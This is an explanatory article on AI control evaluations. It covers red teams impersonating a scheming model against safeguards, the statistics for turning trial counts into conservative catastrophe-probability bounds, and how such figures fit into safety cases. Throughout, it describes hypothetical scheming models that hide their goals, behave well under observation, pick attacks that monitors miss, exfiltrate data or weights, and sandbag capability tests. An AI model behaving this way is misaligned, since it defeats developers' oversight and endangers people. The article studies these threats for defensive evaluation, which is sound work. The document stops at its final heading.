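# AI control evaluations as a source of conservative catastrophe-probability estimates

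## What does a control evaluation estimate?

In a control evaluation, a team of testers plays the part of a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) model and tries to cause serious harm without being detected, against a fixed set of safeguards. Researchers use the number of successes and failures to try to bound the probability that a real deployment would end in catastrophe if its model were hostile.

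Control evaluations estimate the probability of catastrophe indirectly because there is no failure rate to look up. Nobody has documented a case in which an AI model hid its aims from its developer and went on to cause a catastrophe. Aircraft designers work towards a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour, though *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that even this figure is a target for their argument, not a measurement. Alignment research, the effort to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend, cannot compute against a comparable number because it has no base rates, its systems keep changing, and nobody has a workable list of the ways they can fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give a technical reason in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Developers fit a model to data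 rather than assembling it from parts whose function they know, so they have no blueprint from which to derive how it will behave.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts of catastrophic AI risk have mostly responded to this uncertainty with narratives and sets of scenarios, and seldom with explicit probabilities. Nuclear engineers also face accidents that have not happened yet, and they analyse the risk in advance. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference of AI scientists, recommends doing the same for AI, and suggests trying to quantify the chance that each promising way of controlling AI systems will succeed.

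Watching the model more closely does not fill the gap. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates a rate of harm below which a passive benchmark (a fixed set of test items) would have to be infeasibly large to provide the evidence of safety she specifies. A hostile model would also have reason to behave well during tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A control evaluation assumes that the model misbehaves and measures how often the misbehaviour gets past the safeguards, so it can be run without estimating how often the model would misbehave.

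### The two teams and the attempt

A scheming model pursues goals its developer does not want and hides this. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, add that it is strategic, planning over many steps and acting when the risk of discovery is low or the gain is worth the risk. Earlier writers used "scheming" for a strategy that a model might follow during its training. Balesni and colleagues do not limit the term to training, so it also covers a model that starts scheming partway through deployment.

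The blue team designs and runs the safeguards, which may include monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and human review. The red team plays the scheming model, either by devising the attacks itself or by setting up an AI model to carry them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes ordinary red-teaming as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, which can be open-ended. In a control evaluation, the red team has a stated target, and the evaluators count how often its attacks succeed.

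The unit of the count is the attempt, meaning one try at an undetected catastrophic action, whose harm is complete or irreversible before anyone can stop it. An attempt can succeed, be caught by the safeguards, or fail unnoticed. If an alarm sounds an hour after the harm became irreversible, the attempt still counts as a success.

What counts as catastrophic is a choice, and published definitions differ widely. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, start at tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. For events in which AI systems escape human control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition that requires regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. Testers cannot stage harm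 on any of these scales, so they score an earlier event that could lead to it, such as sensitive data leaving a company. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the link between that event and the catastrophe.

### The quantity

With these terms in place, the quantity that a control evaluation estimates is

P(undetected catastrophic action during the deployment | the model is scheming, and the stated safeguards are in use)

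where the upright bar means "given that". This is the conditional estimate. Suppose, with an invented figure, that it comes to 5 per cent. That does not mean that one deployment in twenty will end in catastrophe. It means that one in twenty would, if every one of them ran a scheming model behind these safeguards. How likely a model is to scheme in the first place is a separate and much disputed matter, which enters only when someone wants a figure for overall risk.

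The estimate applies only while the evaluated safeguards are in place. It no longer holds if the developer switches off a monitor, or if someone steals the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) and runs a copy without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a prerequisite of the argument. The estimate also covers a stated period, which they call the deployment window, and extending the window requires a new assessment.

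Balesni and colleagues place much the same quantity at the end of a longer product:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(AI causes an unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

A control evaluation provides evidence about only the last factor in the product. The paper offers the product as a way to organize reasoning, and warns that numbers from the methods of the time would very likely be miscalibrated.

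Control evaluations score an attempted catastrophe as a safe outcome whenever the safeguards catch it, because the harm did not happen. Catching the attempt also gives the developer evidence that the model is scheming, so the developer can take it out of service before it tries again. If an attempt fails unnoticed, the model stays in service.

In a hypothetical example, 2 in 100 attempts succeed against one set of safeguards, and the other 98 trigger an alarm. Against a second set, only 1 in 100 succeeds, but just 9 trigger the alarm and 90 fail undetected. The second set looks twice as good if we compare success rates per attempt. But if a model keeps trying, at constant odds, until it either succeeds or triggers the alarm, its chance of success is 2% against the first set and 10% against the second. The second figure is higher because the model can try again after an undetected failure,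 and 1 in 10 of the remaining attempts succeeds.

All this assumes that someone acts on the alarm. Balesni and colleagues expect that safeguards would catch most failed attempts, so a model in deployment, unlike the red team, could not learn by trial and error. But they note that some arrangements respond to suspicious behaviour by temporarily handing the work to a weaker, more trusted model without calling in a human. Under those arrangements, a scheming model might fail many times without anyone noticing.

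### From the test to the number

A bank can test its fraud checks by hiring fraudsters. It leaves the checks as they are, has the fraudsters try to move money out of test accounts, and counts how often the money is gone before anyone raises the alarm. The bank learns how often a fraudster would get away with it, but not how many of its customers are fraudsters.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed tests of this kind for AI models in the December 2023 paper *AI Control*. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, later outlined a safety case based on such tests. A safety case is a formal argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example is an imagined AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself, inside an AI company.

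The blue team first finalizes the safeguards, because if they changed during the test, the result would not apply to any single version. The test also needs a clearly defined environment and limits on the red team. AISI gives the example of whether the red team may refine its attacks over repeated tries.

Then the red team attacks in a proxy environment, a test setting that stands in for the real deployment. In Korbak and colleagues' example, it builds models whose only purpose is to get sensitive data out. This step assumes, as Clymer and colleagues describe, that some of the models or users pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, so the red team has to find that strategy. A red team that stops after a few obvious ideas has not tested the case this assumption describes.

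Scoring comes next and requires judgement. Balesni and colleagues propose a judge to mediate between the red and blue teams. The judge decides whether the red team's intended breach is serious enough to matter, whether the proposed test would reveal it, and whether the attack is fair. If the safeguards are insufficient, the blue team changes them and a new round begins. Any figure from the earlier round then applies only to the old safeguards. The process had been used little when Balesni and colleagues described it.

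The last step is to extrapolate from the red team's results to the deployment. A red team may make hundreds of attempts in a copy of a workplace, while the deployment may run for months in the workplace itself. Deriving a bound from the number of successes and trials is a separate statistical question, and statistics cannot make up for a poor search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, since red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. AISI concludes that a red team's failure counts as evidence in a safety argument only together with positive reasons to think that the team was capable and wanted to succeed.

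### Where the estimate fits in a safety case

Developers in nuclear power and aviation have long written safety cases. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues also report critics' concern that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review.

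The objective can be a number, such as the 0.1 per cent probability of catastrophe over the deployment window that Clymer and colleagues mention as an example. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Over a one-year window, the two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, and neither group recommends its figure. Some developers write safety cases without setting a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no quantified confidence level in Google DeepMind's framework, although the company's assessments take the form of a safety case. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases in general are not meant to estimate likelihood or severity, and need explicit risk models as inputs. A conditional estimate from a control evaluation could be one input to such a model.

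Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a safety case can use by how much they concede about the AI system:

| Argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe with these safeguards around it. |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. |
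| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. |

They expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable. Control is attractive when scheming is the worry because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the model's motives. A scheming model would behave well under observation, so a record of good conduct is weak evidence of good aims. Limits on what the model can do hold whatever its aims are, provided the testers have found its real limits and the model did not hold back during testing.

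Motives matter again if one of the safeguards is itself an AI model. Clymer and colleagues note that the developer then needs a trustworthiness argument for that monitor. The approach also works only while the red team's attacks mark an upper limit on what the system could do. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies the approach to AI systems that manipulate people, argues that this assumption becomes difficult to justify once systems are about as capable as human experts.

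### The four premises

The step from a count in a test to a probability for a deployment rests on four premises.

1. The red team is strong enough. It must be better at getting past the safeguards than the model it impersonates, or its failures prove little and the estimate comes out too low. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to demonstrate this, though they list reasons to find it plausible for the time being: the red team can learn from failed attacks, knows things about the company's security that the model does not, and can enlist weaker AI systems that it trusts.

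2. The game is as long as the deployment. Game length is the number of attempts, or the period of deployment, that the estimate covers. If the red team gets one try and the model in deployment will get a thousand, the success rate of the single try is not the probability anyone wants.

3. The proxy is faithful. Korbak and colleagues require the safeguards to be at least as effective in deployment as they were in the test. Balesni and colleagues give a homely reason why they might not be, which is that human reviewers grow less vigilant after a long quiet spell. Soto (2025), in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, counts the design of test environments that closely mimic deployment among the main challenges of the method.

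4. The scoring recognises a catastrophe. Somebody has to decide in advance which events count, and Balesni and colleagues accordingly demand that the analysis behind the test uncover every unacceptable outcome. If nobody thought of a particular route to disaster, an attempt that went all the way down it would enter the count as harmless.

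## How do red-team trials become a probability?

If the four premises hold, the red team's success rate differs from the true rate only by chance. Evaluators can then use the number of successes they counted to estimate how likely a single attempt could be to succeed. A long deployment may give a model many attempts, so evaluators must use the single-attempt probability to calculate the risk over all of them.

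### The rule of three

Suppose each red-team attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about two in ten million, so observing them would nearly rule out that rate. If p were 0.1%, all 300 attempts would fail about 74% of the time, so the same result would be unsurprising.

The 95% upper limit lies between these two rates, at the value of p for which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

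(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. Statisticians approximate the formula as 3/n, the "rule of three", because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

The method also works when some attacks get through. A red team that succeeds twice in 300 attempts has an observed rate of 0.67%. The upper limit is about 2.1%, the value of p at which two or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%. With one success, the limit is about 1.6%.

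The 1% is an upper bound on the attack's success rate, and the 95% is the confidence level of the method that produced it. If the true rate were 1% or higher, all 300 attempts would fail by luck at most 5% of the time. Raising the confidence level to 99% with the same 300 attempts raises the bound to 1.5%, even though the safeguards have not changed.

The upper limit is higher than a best guess would be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider someone who starts out knowing nothing about a method of developing software and then sees it work n times out of n. That person should expect it to work the next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For safeguards that stopped 300 attacks out of 300, the formula gives the next attack a 1 in 302 chance of getting through, or 0.33%, which is a third of the upper limit.

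### Ten ideas, thirty runs each

If a red team runs each of 10 attack ideas 30 times, the 300 attempts may contain far less information than 300 independent ones. A monitor that reliably flags the pattern behind one idea will probably stop most of that idea's 30 runs, so the second run adds less information than the first, and the thirtieth adds almost none.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect:

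design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per idea, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same idea, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same outcome). With m = 30 and an invented ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5. Dividing 300 by 15.5 gives an effective sample of about 19 attempts, and the upper limit when no attempt succeeds rises from 1% to about 14%. This limit applies to the average success rate over all the ideas that such a red team might come up with, of which the ten are a sample.

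The same 300 runs are worth much more if the red team spreads them over more ideas. These figures again use a correlation of 0.5 and a clean record:

| Ideas × runs per idea | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 × 3 | 2 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 × 10 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 10 × 30 | 15.5 | 19 | 14% |

More repeats would hardly help in the last row, because the effective sample can't exceed 10/0.5, or 20, however often the red team runs its ten ideas. To lower the limit much further, the red team has to think of new attacks.

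Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from runs in which every attack failed, because the outcomes don't vary. They have to take it from earlier rounds in which some attacks worked, or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, where the ten ideas count as ten attempts and the limit is 26%. The correction is also rough when successes are this rare, so 14% is better read as "somewhere above 10%."

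### Picking the best attack

A scheming model would choose the attack idea it expected to work best. If nine ideas never work and the tenth works one time in ten, the average success rate is 1%, but a model that knows which idea works succeeds 10% of the time. Evaluators therefore need an upper bound on the best idea's success rate, and only runs of that idea count towards it. If thirty runs of an idea all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 9.5%, even if the runs are independent.

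Running all ten ideas and reporting the success rate of the one with the most successes favours lucky ideas as well as good ones. If all ten have a true success rate of 5%, then in about seven test rounds out of eight, the best of them will still show at least three successes in 30 runs, an apparent rate of 10% or more.

Overstating the risk can make a useless change to the safeguards look effective. When the blue team makes the change and repeats the test, the attack has only average luck and succeeds about 5% of the time, so the success rate appears to have halved. To prevent this, the red team should finalize the attack, then run it again and count only the new runs, excluding any runs used to tune it.

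Selection by the blue team makes the estimate too low. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of the safeguards, each of which lets through one attack in ten, with 30 independent runs against each version. There is about a 35% chance that at least one version will stop all 30 attacks. If the developer adopts that version and reports the 9.5% upper limit, the limit is false because the true rate is 10%. This happens about 35% of the time, although the method should be wrong only 5% of the time. Here too, fresh runs against the chosen version restore the stated confidence.

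Red-team trials, however many are run, give no information about an attack that nobody tried. This gap is smaller in ordinary software testing, where testers can sample inputs at random in the same proportions as in real use. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) lists such representative sampling among the assumptions behind the standard calculation. A scheming model chooses its attack deliberately, so red-teamers have no such proportions to copy.

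Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance the model would use an attack the red team missed. The trials give no information about that attack's success rate, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In the worst case, the probability that a single attempt succeeds is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%, compared with the 1% limit suggested by 300 trials without a successful attack.

### One in a million

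By the rule of three, it takes about three million attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that an attempt succeeds less than one time in a million. Butler and Finelli described the same obstacle for software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers a system whose probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies around the clock should expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure.

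Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by considering how much failure-free operation can show. After a thousand hours without a failure, an observer with no other information has an even chance of seeing another thousand without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require having already observed a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

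Unlike aircraft engineers, control evaluators can copy the test environment and run thousands of attempts in parallel. In Butler and Finelli's example of faster testing, if a system received only one input a month in service but testers could try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would shrink to 16 days. But faster computers mostly let evaluators repeat the same attacks. If the outcomes of attempts using the same attack idea had a correlation of 0.5, evaluators would need at least 1.5 million different ideas to match three million independent attempts.

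Testing layers of safeguards separately gets round the limit only if their misses are known to be independent. Three monitors that each miss one attack in a hundred would then together miss only one in a million, and a few hundred attempts per monitor would seem to be enough. Engineers had the same hope for running several versions of a program side by side, each written by a different team, and letting them vote. Butler and Finelli show how testing can wrongly suggest that the versions fail independently. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would put the system's failure rate at about 3 in 100 million per hour, when it is no better than 1 in 100,000.

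Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. The problem is worse for monitors of AI models, because a scheming model would look for attacks that all the monitors miss.

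When the evidence doesn't clearly support a very low failure probability, the practical answer is sometimes to claim a higher one. Bishop and colleagues recount the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

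### Adding evidence from outside the trials

Some of the reasoning about Sizewell seems to have been that being fairly confident of a figure better than one in 10,000 justified claiming a more cautious one in 1,000 and treating that as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such an argument could ever be sound, and their answer is an early example of conservative Bayesian inference.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what an assessor believes about the unknown failure rate before the test. The test results then update it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that feasible amounts of testing can support a claim of a very low failure rate only when combined with strong prior beliefs, and that such beliefs need a scientific foundation. Experts find it hard to state a whole distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states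 only part of it, for example "I am 99% confident that the rate is below 0.05%". The analyst then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result.

Write y for the claimed rate and x for the doubt about the claim. Before any trials, the worst prior that fits puts all of the confidence at a rate of exactly y, and all of the doubt at a rate of 1, meaning certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

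y × (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The arithmetic is the same as in the missed-attack example, where a 1% limit and a 10% doubt gave 10.9%. The larger of the two numbers mostly determines the result, and it is usually the doubt. An expert who claims a limit of one in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that claim to treat a limit of one in 1,000 as certain.

Clean trials quickly lower the worst-case probability of failure. A system that always fails could not have passed any of them, so the worst prior must now place the doubt at a lower failure rate that is still bad but could plausibly have produced no failures. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%. The worst-case probability of failure starts at 1.05% and falls to 0.057% after only 50 clean demands. Further clean demands never bring it below 0.05%, because the worst prior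 puts no weight on any lower rate.

To reach a lower estimate, the expert needs a different kind of prior evidence, such as reasons to believe that the system may have no faults. In a control evaluation, this might be an argument that a certain attack is impossible, for example because the machine has no connection through which data could leave. Each clean trial raises the probability that the attack is impossible, even if that probability starts small.

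The worst case falls rapidly from 1.05% to 0.057% only if the trials could have exposed the problem. If the expert's 1% doubt is about an attack that the red team never thought of, a clean record is equally likely whether or not such an attack exists, so it does not reduce the doubt. The worst case then stays at 1.05% no matter how many trials the red team runs.

The method also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they overlooked half of the red team's successes, the 1% limit from 300 clean attempts would become 2%. The basic model also treats the trials as independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports earlier work showing that small departures from independence can change the results considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)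 extends the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated.

This kind of caution requires many more trials. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many clean trials an assessor needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will also go well. Under a uniform prior, in which all failure rates are equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602. An assessor who keeps only three coarse statements from that prior and assumes the worst about everything else needs 46,861. If one trial fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

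The totals with one failure depend on a judgement about repairs. If engineers fix the fault after a failure and restart the count from zero, they leave the failure out of the evidence and, under the uniform prior, need only 4,602 further clean trials. Keeping the failure in the count and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more conservative. A blue team that patches its safeguards after a successful attack faces the same choice. Even keeping the failure doesn't cover the worst case, since Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much damage it does.

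A result that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". The worst prior for the next demand differs from the worst prior for the next thousand, so Bishop and colleagues warn against simply compounding the single-demand figure. An assessor who wants the lowest confidence in a stated bound, as in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), must find yet another worst prior.

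For very low rates, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, which someone has to justify. A developer might point to a good record with earlier models and similar safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument for software and found that it supports only modest claims, because past successes are usually few and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar a new product is to the old ones. The objection seems at least as strong for AI models, which change a lot from one generation to the next.

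### From the premises to the top claim

The final figure must also account for doubts about the four premises. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study how doubts about the parts of a safety case combine. They use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. It offers two rules for calculating confidence in an argument in which every part must hold. The product rule multiplies together the confidence in each part. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1.

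If confidence in each of the four premises were 95%, a figure invented for illustration, the product rule would give 0.95^4, or 81%, confidence in all four together, and the sum-of-doubts rule would give 80%. Being 95% confident in all four together would require nearly 99% confidence in each.

The product rule is valid only if the premises are independent. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts rule, but that rule gives a valid lower limit on confidence even without independence, because the probability that at least one premise fails can't exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities. The true confidence could be as high as 95% if the premises tend to fail together, perhaps because one hurried team built both the attacks and the test environment.

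Barrett and colleagues try the rules on a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack within a day, revise the safety case within five more days, and take the system offline within one more day. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in these three claims, and further values for the steps that connect them to the evidence and to the conclusion, the product rule gives 20%. The other rule gives zero because the doubts add up to more than 1. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven components would need a confidence of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more components.

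Being 80% confident in the premises does not mean that the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Barrett and colleagues separate a claim from the confidence in the argument for it, and compare that confidence to a weather forecaster's track record. They treat the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of the two, but don't specify the function. Bishop and colleagues give a formula for the worst case. With y = 1% from the trials and x = 20% for doubt about the premises, the probability that a single attempt succeeds is at most 20.8%. Ten times as many clean attempts would lower this only to about 20.1%, so at that point evaluators should spend their time on the premises instead.

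The worst case is extreme because it assumes that every attempt succeeds if any premise fails. An analyst might instead judge, without support from any trial, that 10% of attempts would succeed in that case, which lowers the total to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8%.

Both rules can also give a careful safety case a worse score than a sketchy one, because each extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues follow Bloomfield and Rushby's account of Assurance 2.0, in which assessors may adjust the numbers by hand. This brings back the subjectivity that the calculation was meant to limit. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems, and suggest that if the goal is a probability, the safety case should argue for that number explicitly. A developer relying on a control evaluation would then have to defend a figure for how often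 attacks would succeed if the red team had missed something.

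## In what sense is the estimate conservative?

An estimate is conservative if it is at least as high as the true probability. People also call an estimate conservative when it rests on some pessimistic assumptions, but such an estimate can still be too low if it omits something else. For example, a household budget that assumes high heating bills but leaves out the rent is too low.

The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, defines conservatism as an approach that should lead to a result on the safe side of the best estimate. In one example, the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts and the conservative figure is 60. The opposite of a conservatism is an "optimism". The overall result has to be conservative, but not every input does.

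Control evaluators usually have no best estimate to compare their figure with, so they have to argue assumption by assumption that it is conservative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for people who misuse an AI assistant, a different threat from a scheming model. It claims separately that the main evaluation is conservative, that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and that the calculation of risk from the test results is conservative. The second claim excludes account bans, which have their own evaluation.

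### What pushes the estimate up

Evaluators treat it as certain that the model is scheming. This makes the estimate conservative only as a bound on the overall risk from scheming, which is lower because the model may well have no hidden goals. It doesn't raise the estimate of risk given scheming, since that estimate already assumes the model is scheming.

Control evaluations also assume that the attacker knows the safeguards. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists other assumptions its researchers usually make about the model. They assume that it consistently tries to subvert the safeguards, knows a lot about the tasks it will receive, and plans its strategy well without leaving a readable trace. They also assume that all its copies follow one coordinated plan and that it can keep its attacks very close to a chosen rate, such as one time in 10,000.

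Some of these assumptions are quite plausible. A model may have read about its developer's safety measures in its training data, or may infer them from what happens to its work. It would not need to be superhuman to plan around them, since Redwood Research guesses that a person with an IQ of 140 who knows game theory could often find a near-optimal strategy against the expected safeguards in under an hour. But Redwood doubts that most of the risk lies in cases where every assumption on the list holds, because the first dangerous models may be less competent and less coherent than those assumptions imply.

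Cryptographers have long made the same assumption about what an attacker knows. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A former US National Security Agency official described a standing assumption that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Redwood Research considers the analogy imperfect, since a developer may have far more control over what reaches its own models.

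Evaluators count every undetected success in the test as a catastrophe. If the red team gets sensitive files out unnoticed, the attempt scores the same as a theft that led to thousands of deaths, although many real thefts would not lead to a catastrophe. Using the 95% upper limit raises the estimate a little further, but this only protects against the estimate being too low because of luck in the trials.

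### What pushes it down

The estimate comes out too low if the red team is weak or misses a route to harm.

Safety Case Forum describes a nuclear safety case whose author learned of two fires at the facility in the last ten years. The author argued that steps taken since would prevent any more, and then used a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years, which is 2,000 times lower than the recorded rate. A blue team that patches two successful attacks and then treats the danger as gone makes the same mistake, because there may be other attacks, like other causes of fire, that have not turned up yet.

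Safeguards can also work worse in practice than in the test. A monitor may see every action in the test environment, but only some of them in a company where different teams keep different logs.

The last problem is that a company may respond too slowly after it catches an attempt. Suppose an alarm stopped all 300 of a red team's attempts, which gives an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. If staff at the real company answer one alarm in twenty too late, and there is no other safeguard, about 5% of attempts would succeed.

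### Why the errors do not cancel

The pessimistic assumptions might make up for the optimistic ones, but nobody can know this without measuring both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control evaluation gives a figure of 1%, that there is a 10% chance the model is scheming, and that the true success rate is 30 times what the red team reported.

| Quantity | True value | The stated 1% is |
|---|---|---|
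| Catastrophe, given a scheming model | 30% | 30 times too low |
| Overall risk from scheming | 10% × 30% = 3% | 3 times too low |

Treating scheming as certain overstated the overall risk tenfold, but the red team understated the success rate thirtyfold, so the 1% estimate was too low. If the red team had understated success only fivefold, the overall risk would have been 0.5%, and 1% would have been a valid upper bound. It would still have been only a fifth of the risk conditional on scheming. The stated figure is 1% in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which case applies.

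Whether another pessimistic assumption makes the stated figure a valid bound depends on how often an undetected success in the test would correspond to a real catastrophe. In the thirtyfold case, if one in five would, the overall risk is 0.6% and the bound holds, but if one in two would, the risk is 1.5% and the bound fails. Evaluators would need to estimate this fraction separately, because they can't get it by counting successes.

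Some pessimistic assumptions can't compensate for a given error, however pessimistic they are. For example, telling the red team everything about the safeguards makes its attacks stronger, but the estimate still omits any attack route the team never thinks of.

Safety Case Forum lets analysts use an optimistic input only if they know the rest of the calculation is conservative enough to keep the overall result on the safe side. For example, they may then use the average radioactivity of some waste, even though many containers will exceed it. The Forum also supports the principle that analysts should identify the areas of optimism and uncertainty in a safety case, and how much these matter, as well as any conservatism they claim. A developer following this principle would report the red team's likely shortcomings alongside the assumption that the model is scheming.

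### Assumed strategy, measured ability

Redwood Research measures how good the model is at carrying out attacks, rather than assuming its ability is unlimited. If evaluators assumed unlimited ability, some attack would always succeed, and the estimate would be 100% for any safeguards they tested. A developer couldn't use that estimate to choose between safeguards or tell whether a change had improved them.

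In the first control experiments, the red team's setup sometimes got a hidden flaw in code past every safeguard. The researchers measured how often this happened and used the proportion as a conservative estimate of the risk.

The generous assumptions apply to planning. The red team can study the kinds of task the model will get, practise against the monitor and calculate how often to attack. It can't see the specific test tasks in advance, so the model has to produce an attack that fits each one during the test. Redwood Research proposed calling these evaluations "plan-conservative".

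Testers assume the model plans well because they would struggle to measure its planning ability. They normally measure a skill by training the model to do its best on many tasks and then testing it on new ones. But beating a set of safeguards may take only a few strategic insights, and once training has supplied them, testers can't tell whether the model would have had them on its own. Writing code with a hidden flaw is easier to test because testers can produce many different examples.

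Because the model's ability is measured, the estimate can be too low or too high. It will be too low if the model hides what it can do or if the training fails to bring it out, and too high if the training teaches the model new skills. Only an overestimate errs on the safe side. Redwood Research wants testers to guard against both errors, which makes sense for a measurement but means that this part of the estimate isn't conservative by design.

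### A margin of safety

Evaluators can allow for errors in measured ability by showing that the model is far from being able to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues call this a "margin of safety". They want one because red teams will inevitably miss some threats, and because better software built around a model can make it more capable after the test.

To find the margin, testers measure a dangerous ability on a continuous scale. They can test the model on components of the dangerous task or on easier versions of it. In an illustration by Clymer and colleagues, a series of increasingly difficult tasks ends with the dangerous one, a real-world cyberattack carried out without human help. If the model can manage only the second task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the attack.

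A simple count of successes doesn't distinguish a model that nearly succeeded every time from one that never got past the first step. If no attempt in 300 succeeds, the upper limit is 1% in both cases. The easier tasks show which case applies.

Clymer and colleagues think that control arguments can be highly conservative when the safety margin is large. They wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, seemed far from being able to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. That margin applied only to GPT-4, so it would have to be shown again for a newer model. In a control evaluation, testers could look for a margin by switching off one of the safeguards or giving the red team extra help. If the attacks still fail, the full set of safeguards is stronger than it needs to be to stop them.

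The margin is a difference in difficulty, and there is no agreed way to convert it into a probability. The margin is reassuring only if the model's ability grows gradually enough for testers to notice it moving up the series. A model that deliberately underperforms on the easier tasks will seem to have a wider margin than it has. The series also leads up to an attack the red team thought of, so it does not measure how close the model is to carrying out one that nobody considered.

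### The case against conservative figures

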